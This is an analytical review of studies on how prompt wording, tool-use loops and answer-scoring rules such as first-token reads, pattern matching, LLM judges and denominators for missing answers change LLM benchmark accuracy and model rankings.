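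The domains differ in how much the tools do. One call to the right tool answers any molecule or graph question. In music, the tools return the right answer on 99% of questions about the number of bars but only 63% of those about the key. For table and mathematics questions, the tools look up values, do arithmetic or solve equations, and the model has to combine the results. The table gives the range of average scores across the six models in two of the domains.

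| Condition | What happens | Molecules, % | Tables, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model answers at once, without working | 38–52 | 39–63 |
| Reasoning | The model writes its working first | 46–57 | 55–75 |
| Tool loop | The model may call tools up to six times | 75–100 | 22–70 |
| Empty tools | Same loop, but every tool returns "no information" | 33–51 | 19–68 |
| Supplied report | The prompt contains the tool's output, and there is no loop | 98–100 | – |

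Three of the models also ran with their *native interface*, the tool-call format their developers trained them to use, instead of the plain-text loop.

The models did no better on molecules with empty tools than when they answered directly, so the gain there comes from the information the tools provide. All six models scored lower on tables with the tool loop than with reasoning alone. Four of the six also scored lower on mathematics, where Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56% to 30%. Empty tools lowered scores in both domains by about as much as the real tools did, so most of the loss comes from having to work inside the loop.

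### Higher scores, wider spreads

Compared with reasoning alone, the tool loop widened the wording spread for many pairs of models, although Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted before reading the results that tools would halve it for every pair. In the molecule domain, six models make 15 pairs, and the researchers wrote each molecule in four notations, which gives 60 comparisons. The tool loop widened the spread in 37 of them and narrowed it in two. In each of the other domains, it widened the spread in between a quarter and two fifths of the comparisons. The median increase was 12 points in molecules and between 3 and 8 points elsewhere.

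These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 60 comparisons share models and items. The researchers also treat them as exploratory, since their significance test may be unreliable when two conditions differ a lot in accuracy. The sizes of the spreads are better evidence. For molecules, the median spread was 17 points with the tool loop and 2 points with supplied reports.

The models were nearly perfect on molecules with supplied reports, which leaves little room for spread, but this ceiling can't fully explain the result. In music, the models scored only 57% to 60% with supplied reports, and no spread was wider than with direct answers. Spreads were also no wider than with direct answers when the researchers replaced about a quarter of the molecule and graph reports with wrong ones, and when three models were given the report and reasoned before answering.

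In the tool loop, the wording also changed which model scored higher. Of the 15 model pairs, four reversed order in molecules, four in music and two in mathematics, with each model in the pair leading by more than five points under some wording. No pair did so in any domain when the models answered directly or reasoned without tools. Still, picking the best model under one wording and scoring it under the other four lost only 3 points on average in music and less than 1 point elsewhere.

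Much of the extra spread comes from individual models with unstable accuracy. Every graph comparison that widened includes Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on graphs varied by 24 points across wordings in the tool loop. Every mathematics comparison that widened includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose accuracy varied by 36 points.

### Splitting accuracy by whether the model called

Let c(w) be the call frequency under wording w. Let a₁ be the model's accuracy on the items where it made a call, and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. The items with a call contribute c(w)·a₁ to overall accuracy, and the others contribute (1 − c(w))·a₀. Adding the two and rearranging gives

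acc(w) = a₀ + c(w)(a₁ − a₀).

Suppose model A answers 98% of items correctly when it calls the program (a₁ = 0.98) and 45% when it doesn't (a₀ = 0.45). These numbers are invented. If it calls the program on 95% of items under one wording and 55% under another, its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.53 = 95.4% under the first and 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.53 = 74.2% under the second. The 21-point drop equals the 40-point fall in call frequency times 0.53, the difference between a₁ and a₀.

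Suppose a model B has the same a₁ and a₀ but calls the tool on 85% of items under both wordings, so it always scores 90.1%. A leads B by 5.3 points under the first wording and trails it by 15.9 under the second, which is a reversal even under the five-point rule. The two models are equally accurate with the tool and equally accurate without it, and differ only in how often they call it.

The molecule results come close to this simple case. When a model called the program, it was right 97% to 100% of the time under every wording, so its overall accuracy rose and fell with how often it made the call.

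The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of results. The gap a₁ − a₀ doesn't measure how much a tool call would help on a given item, because the model chooses which items get one. A model might skip the tool only on molecules small enough to count unaided and get 96% of those right. With a₁ at 98%, the gap would be 2 points, even if the model would have got most of the larger molecules wrong without the tool. The gap can also overstate the benefit, because a model that skips the tool after misunderstanding the question may still be wrong if it makes the call.

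The wording can also change a₀, for example if a request for a single letter leads a model to leave out its working. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore separate the effect of call frequency from changes in a₀ and a₁. Write g for a₁ − a₀, and mark with an asterisk the values pooled over all five wordings. Then

acc(w) − acc\* = ½(c − c\*)(g + g\*) + [(a₀ − a₀\*) + ½(c + c\*)(g − g\*)].

The first term is the part of the change associated with call frequency, and the bracket is the part associated with accuracy within the two groups. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the share of variation in the accuracy difference that moves with the first term. It was 94% in molecules, 75% on graphs and 57% in music, but only 6% in tables and 7% in mathematics. Where the tools return only intermediate values, the wording must act mostly in other ways, such as by changing which items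 get a call, which tool the model picks or what it does with the result.

Four models changed their call frequency on molecules by more than 10 points across wordings. On items where one of these models called the program under some wordings but not others, its answer also changed between right and wrong 58% to 63% of the time, compared with at most 28% on items where its decision to call stayed the same. Overall call frequency can hide these changes on individual items. Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency on graphs stayed within 6 points across wordings, but it switched between calling and not calling on 38% of the items, counting each notation separately.

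### Seven changes to the loop

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed the molecule loop in seven ways to test whether call frequency causes the wider spreads. The table covers six of these changes for the three models tested. Each cell gives the range of call frequency across wordings, in points, followed by the mean call frequency. The last column counts how many of the 12 comparisons among these models had a wider spread than with direct answers.

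| Change to the loop | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Wider comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 (84%) | 27 (50%) | 22 (89%) | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the length limit | 41 (85%) | 25 (53%) | – | 4 of 4 |
| No answer-format clause | 35 (83%) | 21 (68%) | 8 (95%) | 7 of 12 |
| First answer without a call refused | 1 (99%) | 14 (77%) | 21 (91%) | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 (97%) | 6 (94%) | 0 (100%) | 0 of 12 |
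| Third tool description | 34 (88%) | 30 (64%) | 11 (98%) | 9 of 12 |
| Half of the reports wrong | 42 (84%) | 25 (49%) | 23 (89%) | 0 of 12 |

The longer limit made almost no difference to how often the models called the program, which rules out running out of space as the general explanation for missed calls. The heavy-atom item looks like a case where a model meant to call the program but ran out of space, though it isn't typical.

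On graphs, removing the clause about the form of the answer reduced the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's call frequency across wordings from 69 points to 9. The clause mattered even more for Qwen2.5-72B, a larger and older model tested separately. Under the wording that ends "Respond with only the option letter", it called a tool on at most 3% of items. It called one on at least 61% under each of the other four wordings, three of which also ask for only the letter in slightly different words. With the clause removed from every wording, it called a tool on every item. The model probably took the instruction literally, since a line that calls a tool is not an option letter. Removing the clause had much less effect on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

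Rejecting the first answer given without calling the program fixed the problem for Qwen3-8B. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B often answered again without calling it. The rejection halved Phi-4's range and left Llama's unchanged on molecules, but it cut Llama's range on graphs from 69 points to 12.

The second tool description worked for all three models and the third didn't. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description drastically raise how often models choose it over its competitors. In the molecule loop, no tools competed for the same question, but the description still affected whether the model called a tool at all.

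Wrong reports removed the extra spread without changing how often the models called the tool. In the invented example, if half the reports are wrong and the model relies on them, a₁ drops from 0.98 to about 0.49, barely above the 0.45 without a call. By the identity, a 40-point change in call frequency then moves accuracy by less than 2 points. Model comparisons became stable because the tool had become almost useless, so a narrow spread is not evidence that a tool loop works well.

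The seventh change was the native interface, which the researchers tried on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. All three models then called a tool on every molecule item under every wording, and the number of wider comparisons fell from 10 of 12 to none. On graphs, it fell from 4 of 9 to 1. But on tables, Mistral's call frequency ranged from 28% to 90%, depending on the wording. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's ranged from 24% to 84%, whereas it had varied by no more than 9 points with the plain-text loop.

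### The call decision inside the model

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked for the point inside Qwen3-8B where it decides to call a tool. With this model's native interface, the first token of the response shows the decision because it is either a special marker that opens a call or ordinary text. They built pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs where only the first verb led to a call. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states over 300 pairs to get a single vector. On 200 other pairs, adding the vector to the state for "discuss" always produced a call, and subtracting it from the state for "write" always prevented one.

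Asking a model to discuss a function is a different request from asking it to write one, so this isn't a test of paraphrase. Selecting the pairs in advance also guarantees a clean contrast. The result on the text around the request is more useful for understanding prompt wording. Gong and colleagues removed parts of that text and measured the average probability that Qwen3-8B would start its response with a tool call.

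| Text around the request | Neutral request, % | Request for analysis, % |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool list and call format | 85 | 0.4 |
| Role and call format | 95 | 41 |
| Call format only | 100 | 99.5 |
| Role and tool list | 0 | 0 |

Instructions on how to format a call make the model inclined to call a tool, whatever the request. Adding a list of tools makes this inclination depend on how the user phrases the request. Part of this effect comes from the list's length, because replacing the list with unrelated text of the same length partly reproduced it. This fits a test in which one tool description made calling almost independent of the wording while two others did not, although that test used a plain-text loop and a different call format.

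### How far the loop results extend

All the loop results come from open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the software always took the most probable token. Size alone doesn't predict stability. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called tools at almost the same rate under every wording, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's rate varied more than any other model's. Turning on a separate reasoning phase for Qwen3-8B reduced the share of molecule items on which it called a tool from 84% to 12%.

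Five wordings are also a small sample. For three of the models, adding five more wordings made the typical molecule spread 2.9 times as large in the loop and 1.1 times as large for direct answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resampled the wordings as well as the items, only 6 of the 37 widened molecule comparisons stayed clearly above zero. The results are good evidence that a tool loop can widen spreads, but weak evidence about how any particular pair of models would compare under new wordings.

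The tools also made the task unusually easy. In molecules, the model only had to name a tool, which then read a clean copy of the item. A model that has to fill in the details of a call could also get those wrong.

### Reworded requests in function calling

*Function-calling* tests measure whether a model can fill in those details. The model reads a request and a list of functions, then writes a call, which must have the right function and parameter values. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, took 200 requests from a widely used leaderboard and had Llama-3.1-70B rephrase them without changing their meaning. All nine models they tested, which date from 2024, scored 7 to 17.5 points lower on the rephrased requests.

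The models' ranking also changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the fewest points and rose from eighth place to second. Granite 3.1 8B, which had led Claude by 3 points on the original requests, trailed it by 7.5 on the rephrased ones.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor blame most of the loss on the scoring. For example, one request asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the answer key accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The rephrased request uses "Miami,FL", so models wrote "Miami, FL" in the call and the scorer marked it wrong, though any weather service would probably understand it. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched parameter values. If most of those are like the Miami case, the new model ranking partly reflects which models happened to copy a spelling missing from the answer key.

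*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects. It tested 21 models, nearly all of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 199 single-turn items. Typos and paraphrases, in either the request or the tool descriptions, lowered each model's accuracy by an average of 0.9 to 4.9 points, so the gap between any two models changed by at most 4 points. These averages cover four kinds of change, and a single wording could move the gap further. With 199 items, each model's loss also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

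Other changes in the same test lowered scores far more. Runtime errors, such as a tool that times out on the first call, lowered them by about 30 points, and misleading information about the tools lowered them by about 40. For example, the list might contain a wrong function whose name suggests that it is cheap or fast, and models picked it even when its description gave a higher cost. Such a name gives the model a false hint about which tool to use, so it is more than a paraphrase, but a tester who writes tool descriptions carelessly could introduce the same problem.

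Neither test is likely to reveal much about skipped calls, because every correct answer is a function call and a model has little reason to reply in prose. In the molecule loop, by contrast, a model always had the option of answering without a tool and could sometimes be right.

### Newer agents

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, mainly gpt-5.6-terra, on tasks that need several actions. The tasks came from two benchmarks of office-style work. ToolTalk has 50 conversations, each counted as a success only if the agent makes every required call and takes no wrong action. The 90 email tasks from WorkBench were scored on whether the agent left the mailbox and other records in the right state. An LLM rewrote each request in several styles, and another LLM checked that it still asked for the same thing. The table shows the change in success for some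 of the styles, averaged over three runs.

| Style of the request | ToolTalk, points | WorkBench, points |
|---|---|---|
| Original (success rate) | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct, as a plain command or question | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect, as a hint or stated need | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | −9.0 | +4.1 |

The direct rewrites serve as a control. They went through the same rewriting process as the indirect and formal ones but had little effect, so most of the loss from indirect and formal phrasing must come from the style.

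On ToolTalk, Chen and colleagues also tested gpt-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6. With indirect and formal requests, the share of required calls that the three models made fell by 7 to 17 percentage points, but how often they took a wrong action did not change significantly. This resembles the skipped calls in the molecule loop, though these models are much newer and the requests were in ordinary English.

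An indirect request may not be equivalent to the original wording. If someone only mentions that a meeting still isn't in the calendar, a cautious assistant might reasonably wait to be asked, and the benchmark counts that as a failure. Two of the researchers agreed completely on whether 120 rewrites kept the original intent, but a rewrite can keep the intent and still leave it unclear whether the agent should act without confirmation. This objection doesn't apply to formal requests, which state the task in full sentences and still lower scores by 12 to 14 points.

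In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of wording depended more on the task. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five paraphrases of each task. Most of the frontier models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests with a fixed set of tools. Several models lost a lot on GAIA, whose questions call for web searches, code and file handling. They suggest that a small misreading does little harm on τ-bench because it has few valid sequences of tool calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can start a different search and lead the agent further off course at each step.

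Some of their paraphrases may change the task, though. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the city. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks, so a single task is worth almost 4 points.

Their measure of sensitivity is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original, capped at 1. A model that falls from 60% to 48% gets 0.8, but a model that rises from 60% to 70% gets 1, the same as one that stays at 60%. Two models can therefore both look perfectly robust even if the rewording raised one model's accuracy enough to overtake the other.

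## Reading and counting the answer: differences made by the scoring rule

A model can choose the same answer under two prompt wordings and get different scores, because the wording also affects the answer's format, and the rule for reading answers may accept one format and reject the other. If two models tend to use different formats, changing this rule alone can change which model scores higher.

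### How software reads an answer

Suppose a tester turns the calendar item into a multiple-choice question with four start times, (A) 9:00, (B) 10:30, (C) 13:00 and (D) 16:00. The readout that takes the least compute is the *first-token read*, used in Sclar and colleagues' tests. The model writes nothing, and the software records whichever of the four letters is most probable as the first token of the response. In an invented example, the model would begin its response "The only slot that suits everyone is A", so it gives a probability of 0.90 to "The", 0.03 to "B" and 0.02 to "A". The software records B, although the model's written answer would have been A.

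An *answer line* is text added after the prompt so that the probabilities are read where a letter is the natural next token. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add "ANSWER:" and compare the probabilities of the four letters there.

*Pattern matching* works on text that the model has written. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options, the official software searches for "answer is" followed by a letter. *ABCD* (2026) reports that when this search fails, the software takes the last standalone letter from A to J in the output. A reply ending "that is all I know" would then count as option I. Such cases are rare for most models, since about 98% of their outputs in that study fit the main patterns.

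A pattern can also find the right answer and misread it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a rule that the data-science platform Kaggle uses to score grade-school maths problems in several languages. The software takes the last number after a fixed answer phrase, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros at the end of the decimal. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the software reads a correct answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1 and gives the model no credit.

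For mathematics, a *symbolic equivalence* check uses an algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. The software must first find the expression in the model's output. For short answers in words, some testers instead count the words that the answer shares with the reference. Hua and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Fifty years" where the reference is "50 years". One of the two words matches, so the answer earns half a point.

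The most flexible way to read an answer is to have a second model *judge* it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes a judge that receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and returns a verdict. A more limited variant uses the second model only to find the answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-4o-mini extracts the option letter, with pattern matching as a backup.

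Judges make mistakes too. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that roughly 60% to 65% of the best three's errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, so judges like these will overstate accuracy slightly. They also rejected some correct mathematics written in unusual notation, which is the kind of error a judge is supposed to prevent.

### Twelve templates with and without a judge

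Hua and colleagues tested how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way answers are scored. They ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers first with a conventional rule, which for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities of the options, and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge.

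On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a failed readout is a more likely explanation for the low score than a lack of science knowledge. One template tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probabilities of the answer letters at that point carry little information about its choice.

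The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent across templates. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between the rankings under different templates. It also gives the results of a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Rank correlation, rule | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same outcome under all 12 templates, % |
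|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Option probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | Option probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | Option probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | Symbolic equivalence | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |
| SimpleQA | None available | – | 0.81 | 88 |

(The correlations cover the four open models on the first three benchmarks, Llama-3.1 and the three commercial models on NarrativeQA, and all seven models on the last two.)

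The average rank correlation of 0.92 on ARC-Challenge is consistent with one pair of models often swapping places. Under the judge, Llama-3.1 averaged 82.6% and Ministral 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point, while the other gaps between neighbouring models were 2.4 and 4.4 points. With four models, one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.8, so the average would be 0.92 if only those two models swapped places, in about 40% of template pairs.

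On MATH, the symbolic check gave scores as stable as the judge's. Hua and colleagues conclude that well-designed rules can also give steady scores, and that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact of evaluation. They found the same pattern in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. The same problem may affect early results such as the 76-point gap that Sclar and colleagues found, which also came from Llama-2 and a probability readout.

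The multiple-choice results don't isolate the effect of marking, because the models wrote nothing under the probability rule but had to write a response for the judge. Some of the extra stability may come from letting the model write before it chooses an option. If so, the prompt wording affected the model's first guess, not just how the software scored it.

The judge is a smaller worry. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the ARC-Challenge results, and the judge agreed almost perfectly with people on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, which has questions about long stories, but people also agreed less with one another there.

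### What stable averages leave out

The last column of the table qualifies the conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, people judged Gemma-2 consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. On the other 48%, whether it was right depended on the template. This can't be a scoring artifact, because people had read the answers. The four open models' rankings on this benchmark also agreed only moderately (0.50) when the judge scored the answers.

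Requiring the same outcome twelve times is a strict test, and it becomes stricter with every template added. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa, from which one can work out how often two templates disagree. Kappa is defined as

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the average share of questions on which two templates agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Rearranging gives

1 − P = (1 − κ)(1 − Pₑ).

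Two templates disagree on a share of questions equal to (1 − κ)(1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If each answer is scored right or wrong and both templates have accuracy q, 1 − Pₑ is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 0.5. On GPQA Diamond, κ is 0.67, so two templates disagree on at most about 16% of questions. This limit is close to the 14% of items that changed outcome for gpt-5.1 in CombEval. On ARC-Challenge, κ is 0.77 and Gemma-2's accuracy is about 90%, so two templates disagree on about 4% of questions.

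Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge thus had a standard deviation of half a point because gains and losses mostly cancelled, even though two templates disagreed on about 4% of questions and 14% of questions changed outcome at least once. These percentages come from 50 questions per benchmark, so the 52% could be off by about 14 points either way. The low standard deviation is good evidence that rewording the prompt changes the average score little, but much weaker evidence that the answer to a single question will stay the same.

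### Moving the reading to an answer line

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed only where the software reads the answer letter. The model wrote nothing in either condition, so this comparison avoids the problem with Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice test. On graph questions, reading the letter from an answer line instead of the first token narrowed the spread in scores across wordings in 36 of 45 comparisons, and the median spread fell from 25 points to 5. The change narrowed the spread in only 5 of 60 comparisons on molecule questions and 3 of 45 on music questions.

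In the graph result, the spread shrank for Qwen3-8B, which tended to begin with a word and typically gave the four answer letters a combined probability near zero at the first token. It also shrank for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which typically gave the letters nearly all the probability there, so low letter probability cannot be the whole explanation. Across the three subjects, the reduction in spread correlated with the amount of accuracy that the first-token read had hidden (0.58) but not with the probability on the letters (−0.12). A tester therefore cannot validate a first-token read by checking that the letters are probable. The direct check is to score the same items at an answer line.

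Reading probabilities can produce a higher or lower score than reading text, depending on the model. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when software extracted an answer from its text and 86.6% when software compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with text extraction and 59.2% with probabilities, so it leads Gemma-4 by 40 points under the first method and trails by 27 under the second. Berriche and colleagues don't prefer either method in general, because each captures a different interaction between model and test.

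### Marking the same text twice

Applying two scoring rules to the same written answers isolates the effect of the rule. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) did this for 36 open models on 15 tasks. The prompt asked models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. The paper compared pattern matching with labels from a larger model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time.

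On multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching scored Qwen-3 32B 23.8 points too low and Gemma-3 27B 0.1 points too high. This dropped Qwen-3 32B about 18 places in the ranking. Only half a point of its loss came from answers that the software failed to find. The rest came from answers that the software found but did not accept, perhaps because the model wrote out the option as well as the letter. In mathematics, the software could not find an answer in over 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs, and the model's score fell by 30.4 points.

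*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports a similar reversal on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Gemma-3-27B beats Qwen-3-32B under pattern matching but loses to it when either a judge or humans mark the answers. Both comparisons keep the prompt fixed, so wording does not cause the change in ranking. They show that a template's required answer format can favour one model by more than 20 points.

The MATH results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues look quite different from those of Hua and colleagues. Pattern matching followed by the checker Math-Verify agreed with the labels on only 73.3% of answers. One likely reason is that Hua and colleagues gave worked examples, which show the model how to mark its final answer, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues only described the format. Another possible reason is that the 36 models include some very small ones. But both results can also be true of the same checker,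 because a rule that misses the same share of correct answers under every template gives scores that are steady but too low.

Such errors have affected public rankings. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why that model did so badly in mathematics on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The maintainers replied that models of this kind don't follow the format of the worked examples. The leaderboard later adopted Math-Verify, which reshuffled the ranking and raised many scores substantially, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*.

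Better extraction doesn't always change a ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved the software that extracts answers in Korean and scored the outputs again, and rankings by category stayed nearly the same. Extraction errors change a ranking only when they lower some models' scores more than others'.

### Missing answers and the denominator

When the software finds no answer, the tester can count the item as wrong or leave it out. If v is the share of items with a readable answer and a is the accuracy on those items, the first method gives a score of v·a and the second gives a. The first formula also describes a solver pipeline whose failed translations count as wrong, with v as the share of successful translations. Under the second method, a prompt wording can raise a model's score by leading it to give no readable answer to hard questions.

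Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case on a task about the causes of software vulnerabilities. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark's own rule excludes the other 998, which gives a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

A missing answer may not be the model's fault. Another of the benchmarks limits answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The software graded the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because letters in them happened to match. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro returned nothing for 196 of 800 questions. It scored 89.6% on the others, and counting the empty replies as wrong would have lowered its score to about 68%. The researchers treated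 this as a fault in the service and left the model out of their main comparison.

Testers defend both counting unreadable replies as wrong and leaving them out. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong, so that a model can't improve its score by skipping difficult items. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, leaves unreadable replies out. The choice makes little difference there, since counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. It matters more when models give unreadable replies at different rates. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, gpt-oss-20b gave an unreadable reply for 9 of 38,377 documents and Mistral 7B for 2,771. Leaving out the unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points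 under each of three prompts but didn't change the prompts' ranking.

The choice of denominator can also decide whether code appears to help. Tong and colleagues ran a smaller version of their comparison with two frontier models on 350 items. They report percentages of the answers counted for each route, and that count differs between routes. The last two columns below recalculate the percentages over all 350 items, first treating every missing answer as wrong and then as right. *AMEL* (2026), a study of model judgments, also fills in missing replies in both directions to see how far they could move a result.

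| Model and route | Right / counted | Reported, % | Missing counted as wrong, % | Missing counted as right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, plain language | 149 / 350 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4, simulated code | 145 / 350 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4, executed code | 175 / 324 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 57.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain language | 174 / 330 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, simulated code | 116 / 158 | 73.4 | 33.1 | 88.0 |
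| Claude Opus 4.6, executed code | 107 / 138 | 77.5 | 30.6 | 91.1 |

In the reported figures, Opus leads GPT-5.4 by 23.5 points with executed code, and it scores 24.8 points higher with executed code than with plain language. If missing answers are counted as wrong, Opus trails GPT-5.4 by 19.4 points with executed code, and code lowers its accuracy by 19.1 points. GPT-5.4 gains from code under both scoring rules, by 11.4 points as reported and by 7.4 with missing answers counted as wrong. The reported result that execution beats plain language therefore holds for GPT-5.4 under both rules, but for Opus it depends on what happened to the 212 items without a counted answer.

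Tong and colleagues don't explain the missing answers in this table. According to the caption of a neighbouring table, they adjusted the denominators for whether the answers could be parsed, so unreadable output is the most likely cause. Opus is also missing 192 answers in the simulation route, which uses the same response as the execution route. This suggests that most of the trouble arose in the response itself, not in running the code. In *AMEL*, which asked for yes-or-no judgments, 22.3% of Opus 4.6's replies were unreadable.

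If the missing responses contained good programs in a broken format, 30.6% understates what Opus can do with code. If responses were more often missing on the harder items, the 138 counted answers come from an easier sample and 77.5% overstates it. The true figure may well lie between the two. Opus would match GPT-5.4's 50.0% if 68 of the 212 missing answers, about a third, were right. To reach 77.5% on all the items, about three quarters of the missing answers would have to be right.

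The neighbouring table, on models specialised in programming, has the same problem in a milder form. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 47.7% in plain language and 56.0% with executed code, but the second score covers only 284 of 350 items. Over all 350, it is 45.4%, and the gain of 8.3 points becomes a loss of 2.3. Qwen3-Coder gains from execution under either count. The main result from the six older models doesn't have this problem, because every route covers the same attempts.

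## Why a wording that suits one model fails another

The scoring rule explains only some of the cases in which a new wording reorders two models. On graduate-level science questions, the rankings of Hua and colleagues' four open models still agreed only moderately from one prompt template to the next, even after a judge had marked the answers. In such cases, the models themselves respond differently to the same change in the prompt.

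### The part of a template's effect that reorders models

Let acc(m, t) be the accuracy of model m under template t. It splits into four parts:

acc(m, t) = μ + α(m) + β(t) + γ(m, t).

Here μ is the average over all the models and templates. α(m) is how far the model's own average lies above μ, and β(t) is how far the template's average lies above it, so β describes whether a template is easy or hard in general. Whatever is left over is γ(m, t), the *model–template interaction*. Subtracting model B's accuracy from model A's under the same template gives

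acc(A, t) − acc(B, t) = α(A) − α(B) + γ(A, t) − γ(B, t).

The template's average difficulty, β(t), cancels out when models are compared on the same template, so a template that is harder for every model by the same amount can't reorder them. In the invented comparison of models A and B in plain language, A's average lead is a third of a point. The interaction adds 5.7 points to that lead under the first wording and subtracts 6.3 under the second.

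A template and a model can interact without changing which model scores higher. Suppose a template makes one in ten correct answers unreadable, whichever model wrote them. A model at 90% falls to 81% and a model at 50% falls to 45%, so the lead shrinks from 40 points to 36. The order stays the same because the template multiplies every score by 0.9.

The cancellation also requires both models to receive the same template. If A gets an easy template and B a hard one, the difference in difficulty adds to A's lead, and their ranking can change even if both models react to templates the same way.

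### How far models agree on the best wording

The largest test of agreement between models, *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025), uses a very simple reasoning task. It asked seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters whether an item belongs to a set of three or four things, for example whether the four card suits include "North". It combined 3,024 such questions with 2,880 templates, which makes 8.7 million prompts per model. Every prompt asked for a single word, so the models could not show any working.

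Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama-3.2-3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. Yet none of the 480 templates in one family of plain English questions got every answer right on all seven models, and the most common result was a template that was perfect on exactly one. One wrong answer in 3,024 makes a template imperfect, though, so a perfect template and an imperfect one may differ by only 0.03 percentage points. Prompt order is better evidence that the effect of wording depends on the model. Some models did clearly better when the prompt gave the set before the item, and others did clearly better with the reverse order.

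Two thirds of the templates showed the model a few lines of Python and asked what they would output, a simple form of code simulation. Hergert and colleagues found these prompts about as brittle as the English ones. Programs that built the set by splitting a string of words generally lowered accuracy, but had little effect on Llama-3.2-3B. Leaving out a helper function hurt most models and slightly helped Qwen2.5-32B. Using Python did not make the same wordings suit every model when the models still had to work out the output themselves.

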